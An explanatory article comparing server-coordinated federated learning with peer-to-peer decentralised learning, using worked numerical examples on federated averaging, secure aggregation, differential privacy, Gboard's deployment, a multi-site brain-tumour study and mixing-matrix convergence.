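# Federated learning with a central coordinator compared with peer-to-peer learning without one

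## Two ways to build one model from data held by many

Federated learning and peer-to-peer learning are two ways for several parties to train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. In federated learning, a coordinator, usually a server run by a company or institution, collects the models the parties have trained on their own data, averages them and sends back the result. In peer-to-peer learning, which has no coordinator, each party exchanges models with a few others, called its neighbours, and averages the models it receives with its own. Peer-to-peer learning is also called "decentralised learning" or "decentralised federated learning".

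The usual example is a group of hospitals that want a program to find tumours on scans. The program needs examples from more patients and more kinds of machine than one hospital has, but consent rules, data-protection law and contracts often keep hospitals from pooling their records. Deleting patients' names is not enough to protect their identities. *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone can reconstruct a patient's face from a three-dimensional CT or MRI scan. So the hospitals leave the records where they are and move the model instead.

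There is fair evidence that joint training is worth the effort. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles in which joint training beat training at a single site in 83% of comparisons on accuracy. Where a site's own model was not good enough for clinical use, the median gain was between 7.6 and 27 percentage points. Pooling all the data beat joint training in 78% of comparisons on accuracy and similar measures, but where both methods were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was only 0.7 to 1.5 points. These figures support joint training in general, but they don't show whether the hospitals need a coordinator for it.

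### The common objective

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large neural network has billions of them, but one is enough for an example. Suppose that hospitals A, B and C want to predict how many days patients stay after a certain operation, and that their model is a single number, *w*, which is the prediction for every patient. Each hospital has 100 records. Every patient stayed 2 days at A, 4 days at B and 6 days at C.

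The loss measures how wrong the model is. Here it is the square of the error, so at hospital A it equals (*w* − 2)². The gradient is the slope of the loss, which is 2(*w* − 2) at A. A gradient step moves the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, by subtracting the gradient times a chosen step length. If all three hospitals start from *w* = 1 with a step length of 0.1, one step takes A to 1.2, B to 1.6 and C to 2.0. These are their local models. A hospital's update is its local model minus the model it started from, which is +0.2 for A. Real systems usually take the same step but compute each gradient from a small random sample of records, a method called *stochastic* gradient descent.

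What the hospitals want is a global model, one value of *w* that does well on all the records together. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, write this aim as the minimum of a weighted sum:

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),\qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in P_k}\ell(x_i,y_i;w)$$

Here *w* stands for the parameters and *K* for the number of participants. Participant *k* holds a set *P<sub>k</sub>* of *n<sub>k</sub>* records, out of *n* in total. Record *i* consists of an input *x<sub>i</sub>*, such as a scan, and the right answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, and ℓ is the loss on that record. *F<sub>k</sub>* is participant *k*'s average loss, and *f* is the quantity that everyone is trying to minimize.

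In the example, each weight *n<sub>k</sub>*/*n* is one third, and *f* is smallest at *w* = 4. If C had 200 records, the weights would be a quarter, a quarter and a half, and *f* would be smallest at *w* = 4.5. The weights therefore determine how much each participant's patients count. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) lists equal weights for all participants, regardless of size, as the other common choice.

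Averaging local models works because, when each has taken one gradient step, their average equals the result of one step on the pooled records. For local values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, both are 1.6. McMahan and colleagues start from this identity but let each participant take many steps before the server averages, a method they named federated averaging. This greatly reduces communication, but the identity no longer holds exactly. Rieke and colleagues warn that the longer the parties train without synchronising, the weaker the guarantee that they are still minimising the common objective.

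### One round in a star and one round in a graph

The topology of a system is the graph that shows which participants exchange messages directly. With a coordinator, the graph is a star, with the server at the centre and each participant exchanging messages only with it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server selects some participants and sends them the current global model. Each of them trains it on local data. The server then collects and combines the updates, and applies the result to the global model. The next round starts from the updated model. When the participants are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 of them, out of millions or more. When they are organisations, there are usually 2 to 100 in all.

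Without a coordinator, the topology is a graph, generally a sparse one in which each participant has only a few neighbours. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, give the standard form of a round. Each participant computes a gradient at its local model, fetches its neighbours' models, takes a weighted average of them and its own, and applies the gradient to that average. The weights form the mixing matrix, whose entry for two participants is zero if they are not neighbours. Lian and colleagues require each row to sum to 1 and the matrix to be symmetric, so that any two neighbours give each other's models the same weight.

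Now suppose the three hospitals are connected in a line, with B between A and C. A and C each give weight 2/3 to their own model and 1/3 to B's, while B gives 1/3 to each of the three. With the same starting point and step length as before, the two arrangements run as follows.

| | Star: global model | Line: A | Line: B | Line: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
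| After round 2 | 2.08 | 1.49 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
| In the long run | 4 | 3.25 | 4 | 4.75 |

The average of the three models in the line equals the star's global model at every stage. The match is exact because the loss in this example is so simple; for a neural network it would be approximate at best. But no hospital in the line sets out to compute that average, and no single place ever holds a definitive model. C's records first affect A's model in the third round, through B, one round later than in the star.

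The three models also never become identical. Training on each hospital's own records moves its model away from the others, and averaging moves it back. With a step length of 0.1, the two effects balance while A and C are still 1.5 days apart. A step length of 0.01 narrows the gap to about 0.23 days but requires many more rounds. The topology and the mixing matrix also affect how close the local models get to each other and how fast.

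### Unlike data and unreliable participants

The gap between A and C exists only because their patients differ. Data are heterogeneous when their distribution varies from one participant to the next. Researchers call such data "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways this happens, and hospitals can show all of them. One hospital may have far more records than another, or see more cancers. Two hospitals may use different makes of scanner, so the same disease looks different on the image. In the hardest case, doctors at the two hospitals label the same image differently, so no single model can be right at both, and each may need its own.

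Heterogeneous data cause problems in both arrangements. During local training, A's model moves toward 2 and C's toward 6, and the more steps they take between exchanges, the further apart they get, an effect researchers call client drift. In a star, the server at least returns everyone to the same model after every round. Experiments call for some caution because researchers have mostly produced the heterogeneity artificially, by dividing a standard dataset by label. Gabrielli and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to early 2026, found that research on peer-to-peer learning still relies heavily on small, clean image datasets, such as handwritten digits, and they suspect that this makes the methods look readier for use than they are.

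Participants can also be untrustworthy, and researchers distinguish two kinds. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but tries to learn other people's private data from what it receives. This is possible even though the raw data never move. McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple text models, the update reveals exactly which words a user has typed.

A Byzantine participant may send anything, out of malice or because its equipment is broken. If C reports 1,000 instead of 2.0 after the first round, the star's average jumps from 1.6 to about 334. In the line, the false number goes directly to B and reaches A a round later. In a graph, a Byzantine participant can also lie about the connections. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) considers participants that hide honest neighbours, invent links or send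 false reports of who is connected to whom, and criticises earlier work on changing networks for assuming that such information is reported honestly.

Whoever controls the coordinating server may be merely curious or may tamper with the training, and Avent and colleagues treat the two cases separately, as they do for participants. How much a group must worry about these threats depends on who is in it. According to Rieke and colleagues, consortia whose members have signed an enforceable agreement can do without the more elaborate defences, but such an agreement is impractical in large open systems.

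### Origins

Averaging among neighbours is the older idea. In the 2000s, researchers in control theory and sensor networks studied consensus and gossip algorithms, in which nodes find the average of the numbers they hold by communicating only with nearby nodes. *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* (Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2011) applied the idea to machine learning, in the extreme case where each computer has a single record, too little to train a model on. Every computer runs the same algorithm. It uses its record to improve each model it receives, and periodically sends its newest model to a random peer. The method needs no common clock and tolerates lost messages.

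McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the name "federated learning" in a paper posted in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. They had phones in mind, and the first large applications ran on phones, including the word suggestions in Google's Gboard keyboard. Their description of the approach as "decentralized" can be confusing, because it referred to the data, while a central server ran the training. Avent and colleagues later widened the definition to cover organisations such as hospitals and banks, but they kept the server and classed peer-to-peer learning as separate. Meanwhile, most people who built distributed systems saw working without a server as a compromise to accept only when the network required it. Lian and colleagues challenged that view in 2017 by asking whether training could be faster if machines exchanged updates only with their neighbours.

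### What "without external enforcement" means

Advocates of peer-to-peer learning say that a global model forms without external enforcement. This means only that nobody imposes a combined model on the participants. In a star, the coordinator determines the combined model, and every participant it selects starts the next round from that model. In a graph, each participant computes its own average, and any agreement among their models results from many such averages.

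The participants still have to agree on several things beforehand. Averaging parameters makes sense only if all the models have the same architecture, with the same parameters in the same places. The method of Lian and colleagues also requires a common starting point, agreed weights and step length, and usually a common clock. The starting point strongly affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaged their parameters. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random values, but clearly better than both when they had started from the same values.

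For systems without a server, Avent and colleagues ask who decides which model to train and who is responsible for finding the fault when something breaks. They note that a central authority may still do this. Otherwise, the participant who proposes the task can decide, or the group can decide together. Rieke and colleagues expect the negotiation to be laborious for hospitals, because without a central coordinator they must agree on every protocol in advance and all make each later change at the same time.

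A coordinator does not have to control who takes part. In the system of Garcia-Dias and colleagues, a central hub combines the participating hospitals' models, but each hospital decides whether to join a project. Since a September 2026 release, the hub's administrators have been unable to record an approval on a hospital's behalf.

There are three main positions on how such a group should proceed. Defenders of the coordinator would keep it but reduce the trust it requires, for instance through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Defenders of averaging among neighbours would remove the coordinator. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different thing to exchange. Its simulated agents share their beliefs about the world, such as where a predator probably is, rather than parameters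 or gradients. The positions differ on five points: how good the resulting model is, how much communication and time it requires, how much private data it reveals, how well it withstands failures and attacks, and what keeps the participants honest.

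## The case for a coordinator that needs little trust

Defenders of a central coordinator point out that it can start every participant from the same model in each round, weight their contributions by a rule they have all accepted, test the combined model before anyone uses it, and take responsibility for it if something goes wrong. But participants have to trust the coordinator, because its server receives their updates and an update can reveal private data, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced federated learning. Much of the work since then has tried to reduce how much trust participants need.

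### Federated averaging step by step

In each round, the participants that the server has picked at random divide their records into small batches, take a gradient step on each batch, and may go through all their records several times. The server then averages their local models, with the same weights as in the common objective:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here *w*<sub>*t*+1</sub><sup>*k*</sup> is the local model that participant *k* returns in round *t*, and *n* now counts only the records of that round's participants.

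Suppose that hospital A now has 100 records, B has 300 and C has 600, and that local training has brought their parameters to 1, 2 and 4. The new global model is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.1. With equal weights it would be about 2.33. The server has to use the record count each hospital reports, without being able to verify it.

McMahan and colleagues measured how many rounds of communication the extra local steps save. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the images divided at random among 100 participants. Reaching 99% accuracy took 626 rounds when they averaged after every step, and 20 when each participant made five passes over its local data in batches of ten between rounds. When most participants had examples of only two digits, the reduction was smaller, from 483 rounds to 229, and some settings were slower than averaging after every step. The method did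 better on a more realistic test, predicting the next word in 10 million social-media posts by more than 500,000 authors, where it cut the number of rounds from 820 to 35. But too many local passes can make progress stall or reverse, as happened in an experiment with lines from Shakespeare.

### Hiding each update inside the sum

The server needs only the total of the weighted models to compute 3.1, not each hospital's contribution. Secure aggregation relies on this. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known protocol, SecAgg, in 2017, and later protocols build on it.

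Suppose hospitals A, B and C want the server to learn only the sum of their values, which are 5, 7 and 9. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Let the masks be 12 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 3 for B and C.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +12, +4 | 21 |
| B | 7 | −12, +3 | −2 |
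| C | 9 | −4, −3 | 2 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum, 21. (A's own message also happens to be 21.) For a weighted average, each hospital can multiply its model by its record count before masking, and send the count under a mask too. The server then divides the sum of the weighted models by the sum of the counts.

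A real model needs a mask for each of its parameters, and the hospitals must agree on the masks without the server learning them. They do this by key exchange. Each hospital publishes one key and keeps another private. Any two hospitals can then compute the same secret, each from its own private key and the other's public one, but a server that only passes on the public keys cannot. Both hospitals expand the secret into a long list of random-looking numbers to use as masks. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies this method to recordings of brain activity. The participants first convert their parameters to whole numbers, and all sums wrap around at 2<sup>32</sup>, as hours on a clock do at 12. Since a mask is equally likely to take any value in that range, so is the masked number, whatever the parameter's value.

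Dropouts make the protocol more complicated. If C loses its connection after the masks are in place, the server receives 21 and −2, which add up to 19 instead of 12, the true sum for A and B. The extra 7 consists of the two masks that C should have cancelled. Each participant therefore splits its private key into shares beforehand and distributes them, so that a large enough group of the others can rebuild it. A and B send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key, recomputes the two masks and subtracts them.

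*SAFELearning* (2021) explains that this repair creates a new danger if C was only slow. If C's message, 2, arrives after the server has worked out that C's masks add up to −7, the server can recover the 9. Each participant therefore adds a second mask, generated from a private number that it has also split into shares. The others release their shares of the participant's key if it has dropped out, or their shares of its private number if its message has arrived, but never both.

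SecAgg needs enough honest participants to stay online. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), it can tolerate *D* dropouts and still protect each model against *T* participants who pool what they know, as long as more than *T* participants remain. In a group of three, *T* and *D* can both be 1. Rebuilding masks also becomes a serious bottleneck as groups grow.

### What a dishonest server can still do

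A server that controls who takes part can learn private values despite the masks. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how a malicious operator could invent participants. If the operator plays the parts of B and C and enters zero for both, the "sum" is 5, which is A's private value. This is called a Sybil attack, and secure aggregation alone does not prevent it. An operator could also compute the total with and without C, then subtract to get C's value, 21 − 12 = 9.

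Even a correctly computed sum can expose private data, because a model trained on it may memorise details of individual records. *SAFELearning* also points out that secure aggregation makes corrupt updates harder to detect, because the server cannot see updates individually. The server can still test the combined model.

### Differential privacy and who adds the noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, such as a sum or a trained model. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, give the usual definition. A randomised computation *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's contribution, and for any set *S* of possible results,

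$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With ε = 1, changing one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε mean more privacy. In training, the system shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, which limits each participant's influence, and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. As long as somebody adds the noise, the guarantee holds even if everybody else in the round is fake. It therefore also covers the Sybil attack, because the operator would see A's value plus enough noise to hide it.

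Suppose that 10,000 participants each contribute a number to a sum, and that noise with a standard deviation of 1 is enough to hide any one number. A trusted coordinator can add this noise once, to the total. If the participants do not trust the coordinator, each must add that much noise to its own number before sending it. These independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 100, the square root of the number of participants. In a third arrangement, secure aggregation hides the individual numbers and each participant adds only a hundredth as much noise, which gives the total the same noise as with a trusted coordinator.

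| Who adds the noise | Size of each addition | Typical error in the sum | Whom the participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator, once | 1 | 1 | The coordinator, to add the noise and ignore the exact total |
| Each participant, without secure aggregation | 1 | 100 | Nobody else |
| Each participant, with secure aggregation | 0.01 | 1 | Enough other participants, to add their part |

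For sums, the third arrangement seems to give the group the accuracy of central noise without a trusted centre. Bell-Clark and colleagues caution that the result does not extend to harder problems. A gap remains, for example, in training a model over many rounds. According to Eichner and colleagues, the best methods need either careful random sampling of devices or a record of the noise added in earlier rounds, and both are difficult to arrange without a trusted party.

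### Google's keyboard

Google has used federated learning for its Gboard keyboard since a trial in 2017. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that suggest the next word or rank possible corrections. The models are small by current standards, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Google trained a separate one for each combination of language and country, on populations of roughly 0.8 to 16.6 million phones. Each round used at least 6,500 phones, and training took 430 to 3,600 rounds.

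The number of phones per round matters because the noise has to hide only one phone's update, however many phones take part. When the server divides the total by the number of phones, it divides the noise too. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones with rounds of 6,500 phones that had thirteen times as much noise. The noise per phone and the final accuracy were almost the same in both, but the larger rounds gave much stronger privacy. This is a good argument for a coordinator that can reach millions of devices. A phone that averages with ten neighbours cannot reduce the noise in its average this much in a single round.

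Google tested the models on live users. The German model replaced a simpler one based on counts of word sequences, and raised prediction accuracy by 12.49%. The US English model replaced a similar network trained without differential privacy, and the difference was negligible. Users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often, and accuracy rose by 0.11%. Google now requires differential privacy for every new neural language model in Gboard.

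The formal guarantees are less impressive than the accuracy. For the seven models that rank words, ε ranged from 5.13 to 9.56. These values allow one phone's data to make a result about 170 to 14,000 times as likely. They are worst-case upper limits, and actual leakage may be far smaller, but the guarantees themselves are weak.

Users also had to trust Google, whose server added the noise. Xu and colleagues assumed that the server would follow the protocol. They applied secure aggregation to only two of the models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, and found that it made training notably slower. Phone owners could, with considerable effort, check what their phones did, but nobody outside Google could check the server.

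### Hardware that shows which program is running

Google addresses this problem with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also produce an attestation by computing a fingerprint of the program loaded into the protected area and signing it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains how a phone can use this attestation. The operator publishes the program and its fingerprint for anyone to audit. Before sending any data, the phone requests a signed fingerprint from the server and checks that it belongs to an approved program.

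Even when the program is known, an operator could run it many times on the same data and average away the noise. Eichner and colleagues therefore add a ledger, which itself runs in protected hardware and holds the keys to the phones' encrypted uploads. Each upload carries a policy that lists which programs may process it and how often. The ledger releases the key only to those programs and counts each use.

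*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this design that Google has put into production for Gboard. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and the servers do all the training inside protected hardware. The policy attached to each upload contains the complete training program, and phones accept the policy only if it appears in a public log, where outsiders can read it.

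Such a system must get many details right, including where it restarts after a crash. Suppose a program releases a noisy model every ten rounds of training and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise it would release the model from round 200 again with different noise, and the two versions together would reveal more than either alone.

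The new Gboard system stretches the meaning of "federated learning". The definition Google proposed in 2024 requires that participants control which programs may use their data and how well those programs must anonymise it. The system does not meet the older definition, under which the data stay with their holders, because a coordinator trains the model centrally on encrypted uploads that it cannot read.

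In the old system, the server had to wait for phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi, and it used timers to stop any phone from contributing too often. Now it has all the uploads before training starts, so it can use each phone's data equally often and space the uses as far apart as possible, which reduces the noise needed. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's models train faster and are more accurate than before, with stronger privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. The models can also be larger because phones no longer have to train them.

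The user must now trust the chip. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, which describes an earlier use of the same approach, says its promises hold only if processors from AMD, Intel and others work correctly. Eichner and colleagues see this as a division of trust, because private data are at risk only if the hardware fails and somebody at the operator exploits the failure. The argument is reasonable, but the hardware is not fully separate from the operator, because the chips sit in the operator's data centre. The first version of the design also did not cover physical tampering, flaws in the processor or side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing and memory use.

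Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google found that an insider could get around the privacy guarantee of Google's own system through two side channels, the length of encrypted messages and the amount of memory in use. They devised a defence against each, and had built the one for message length. They list four other side channels as open research problems.

Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding such weaknesses, and conclude in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that data should have a second layer of protection. Their system runs secure aggregation inside the protected hardware, so that even a compromised chip would not expose one person's data. Each phone sends a single message, whereas older protocols required phones to stay online through several exchanges, a requirement they say limited the use of those protocols. So far, Google is applying the new system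 to statistics about safety features on Android phones. The Gboard system still decrypts each person's training data inside the chip, so a serious hardware flaw could expose that data.

How much outsiders can check depends on the operator. Apple also uses federated learning for its keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. It encrypts updates with keys that last for one round and adds noise when combining them. But when Eichner and colleagues reviewed Apple's system, the company had not published the code for the phones or the servers.

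### Finding brain tumours at 71 sites

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative used a coordinator in very different circumstances, with a few dozen hospitals and research centres that knew and trusted one another. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Glioblastoma is so rare that no single hospital sees enough cases to train such a model.

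Of the 71 sites, 49 trained the model together through a server at the University of Pennsylvania. These sites had 5,493 patients between them. Sixteen others had supplied public data for the starting model, and the team kept the last six out of training to test the result. In each round, every training site ran the model through one pass of training on its own scans, and the server combined the results by federated averaging inside protected Intel hardware. The team stopped after 73 rounds, having seen no meaningful change since round 42.

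Pati and colleagues measured how well the model's tumour outlines overlapped with those approved by specialists, on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model, trained on 231 public cases, scored 0.62 for the tumour core, the part that matters most to surgeons. Joint training improved this score by 33% on patients whom the participating sites had set aside for testing, and by 27% at the six sites that had taken no part in training. The score for the whole tumour improved by 16% in both tests, although the paper's abstract gives 23%.

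These gains show the value of more data, but most of them came early. A preliminary model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, did about as well on a shared test set as the final one. So did a combination of four models that the largest sites had trained separately. The team did not try peer-to-peer learning. They chose a server because it had done best in an earlier comparison of ways to train across hospitals for this task, with results almost identical to those from pooled data.

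The study also shows what it takes to inspect a model and answer for it. The organisers watched the model's scores during training and could correct errors that changed them a lot. They discovered only afterwards that one site had mislabelled tumours. That site had just 46 cases, too few to visibly harm the model. The hospitals still needed trust even with protected hardware. They relied on personal contacts, encrypted connections and the Intel chip, which the team considered sufficient.

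Most of the work was organisational. Security officers at the hospitals interviewed the team and reviewed its code. The team wrote detailed rules for outlining tumours, held training sessions, and answered many emails. In a survey afterwards, 96% of the sites that had trained the model called the instructions for preparing data essential. Pati and colleagues consider this workload a major obstacle to future studies unless software takes over more of it. The work would remain without a server, because the sites would still need common labelling rules and someone to make sure everyone followed them.

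## The case for averaging among neighbours

Secure aggregation and protected hardware limit what a coordinator can learn, but training still depends on one server and on whoever runs it. Defenders of peer-to-peer learning would rather have no such server, first because no party then sees everything. Gabrielli and colleagues point out that the server in ordinary federated learning has access to every local model. In a peer-to-peer graph, each participant receives only its neighbours' models. A server crash also stops training for everyone, whereas if one participant in a well-connected graph disappears, the others can carry on.

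Averaging among neighbours also spreads the communication load across participants. In each round, a server with 100 participants sends 100 models and receives 100. If the same participants form a ring, 200 models still cross the network, but each participant sends only two and receives two. *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning* (Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity, 2019) adds that nobody has to provide central infrastructure.

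Finally, participants can choose their contacts. A hospital can exchange models with two institutions it already has contracts with, and the group does not have to find a third party they all trust. Participants can also look for neighbours with similar data or computers. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, accept that a large body of research supports the claims about bandwidth and choice of contacts, but dispute the further claim that removing the server makes training more private.

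### One round of D-PSGD

The three hospitals in a line were using the standard method, decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent, or D-PSGD, which Lian and colleagues analysed in 2017. Written as a formula, participant *i*'s new local model is

$$w_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\,w_j^{t}-\eta\,g_i(w_i^{t})$$

Here *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight that participant *i* gives to participant *j*'s model, η is the step length, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient on a random batch of *i*'s own records. The gradient depends only on the participant's own model, so the participant can compute it while the neighbours' models are still arriving.

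Many later papers change the order. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich, 2026) studies a version in which participants take the gradient step first and then average the results. In the line of three hospitals, this would put A at 1.33 after the first round instead of 1.2, and C at 1.87 instead of 2.0, because each would already have received part of B's first step. The three models average 1.6 either way.

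### Four numbers on a ring

The averaging is easier to follow without the training. Suppose four participants, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so that A's neighbours are B and D. They hold the numbers 12, 0, 0 and 0, whose average is 3. In each round, every participant replaces its number with the plain average of that number and its two neighbours' numbers.

| | A | B | C | D | Largest error | Consensus distance |
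|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 72 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| After round 3 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| After round 4 | 3.11 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the consensus distance, a measure of how far apart the local models are. Pasquini and colleagues define it as the average squared difference over all pairs of participants:

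$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{u\neq v}\lVert w_u-w_v\rVert^2$$

Other authors measure each model's squared distance from the average instead. On the ring, both measures fall to a ninth of their previous value each round.

A server would collect the four numbers and return 3 to everyone in a single round. The participants could also get exactly 3 without a server by passing partial sums around the ring until everyone had the total. Data centres use a refined form of this method, known as All-Reduce. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that exact averaging by either method takes time proportional to the number of machines. Averaging among neighbours is less exact, but each round is short.

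### Why the weights must balance

On the ring, the weights *W<sub>ij</sub>* form this mixing matrix:

$$W=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the weight matrix contains the weights that one participant uses when it averages, and each column contains the weights that everyone gives to one participant's model. Every row and every column must sum to 1, but for different reasons.

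If each row sums to 1, nodes that already agree keep their shared value. If A's row summed to 0.9 and everyone already held 3, A would replace its 3 with 2.7. Columns that sum to 1 preserve the total. In the first round, A's 12 is split equally among A, B and D, 4 each, so the ring still holds 12. *Randomized Gossip Algorithm with Unreliable Communication* (2012) relies on the same property for pairs of nodes that average their values.

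This explains how a common result can form without anyone computing it. The total stays at 12 while the differences shrink toward zero, so each of the four numbers approaches 3. No participant adds up all four numbers or needs to know that there are four. A and C never exchange a message, yet after two rounds 2/9 of A's original number has reached C through B and D, and with more rounds the share approaches a quarter. The weights determine the outcome in advance, so the global model "emerges" only in the sense that no participant calculates it.

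The same holds approximately when the participants also train. If the columns sum to 1, the average of all the local models moves in each round by the average gradient times the step length. A server that averaged gradients would take the same step, except that the participants would all compute their gradients at one common model instead of at their own local models. This difference matters less as the consensus distance shrinks.

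Plain averaging can give some hospitals more influence than others. Suppose the three hospitals in a line all use plain averages. A and C then give half their weight to B, and B gives a third to each hospital, including itself. Every row of weights sums to 1, but B's column sums to 4/3, and A's and C's each sum to 5/6. If B starts with 7 and the others with 0, all three settle on 3 instead of the true average, 2.33, because B's position in the middle makes its starting value count one and a half times as much as A's or C's.

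The hospitals can balance the weights without a coordinator. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule in which each participant tells its neighbours how many neighbours it has. To give all participants equal influence, each pair of neighbours divides 1 by the larger of their two counts and reduces the result by a fixed percentage. Each gives the other's model this weight, and every participant gives its remaining weight to its own model. B has two neighbours, so on the line the larger count is always 2. With a reduction of one third, the weight is 1/3, so A and C give their own models 2/3 and B gives its own 1/3. These weights keep the line's average equal to the star's.

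Sometimes a group wants its participants to have unequal influence, for instance because C has 200 records and A and B have 100 each. The participants then also tell their neighbours their intended weights, and the rule changes only C's row. C gives B's model a weight of 1/6 instead of 1/3 and keeps 5/6 for its own. The columns no longer sum to 1, and the hospitals settle on an average in which C counts double. They could instead keep the balanced matrix and multiply C's loss by a larger number. Liu and colleagues prove that the unbalanced matrix can be faster, and they advise giving more neighbours to participants with more weight.

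### How fast neighbours agree

On the ring of four, the speed follows from one observation. A averages every number except C's, so its next number is the total minus C's number, divided by 3. If C holds 3 + *x*, A's next number is

$$\frac{12-(3+x)}{3}=3-\frac{x}{3}$$

If C is too high by some amount, A will therefore be too low by a third of that amount one round later. The same is true of every participant and the one opposite it, so all the errors shrink to a third each round, whatever the starting numbers.

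The spectral gap is 1 minus this factor, so it is 2/3 here. For other graphs, the factor comes from the eigenvalues of the mixing matrix. Each eigenvalue is the number by which mixing multiplies a particular pattern of values. When everyone holds the same value, mixing changes nothing, so that pattern has the eigenvalue 1. Every other pattern is a form of disagreement. The slowest one to fade has the largest remaining eigenvalue, ignoring signs, and that eigenvalue gives the factor. Takezawa and colleagues square the eigenvalue before subtracting it from 1, to match the squares in the consensus distance, so their gap for this ring is 8/9.

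For a ring of *n* participants with the same averaging rule, *Asynchronous Decentralized Distributed Training of Acoustic Models* (2021), a paper on speech recognition, gives the eigenvalues as

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{n}\right),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,n-1$$

With *n* = 4 and *k* = 1 the cosine is zero, so the eigenvalue is again 1/3. With *n* = 100 the eigenvalue is about 0.9987, so the gap is 0.0013. Reducing a disagreement tenfold takes about two rounds on the ring of four and can take about 1,750 rounds on the ring of 100. The slowest pattern to fade is a long wave, with high numbers on one side of the ring and low numbers on the other. In this pattern each participant holds almost the same number as its neighbours, so averaging with them changes little.

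Such a small gap can make the averaging almost useless during training. Suppose 100 hospitals form a ring, and the usual length of stay rises and falls once around it in a smooth wave. With the step length of 0.1 from the earlier example, each hospital's model ends up less than 1% of the way from the value that suits its own patients to the value that suits everyone's. A shorter step length helps, as it did for the three hospitals, but slows training.

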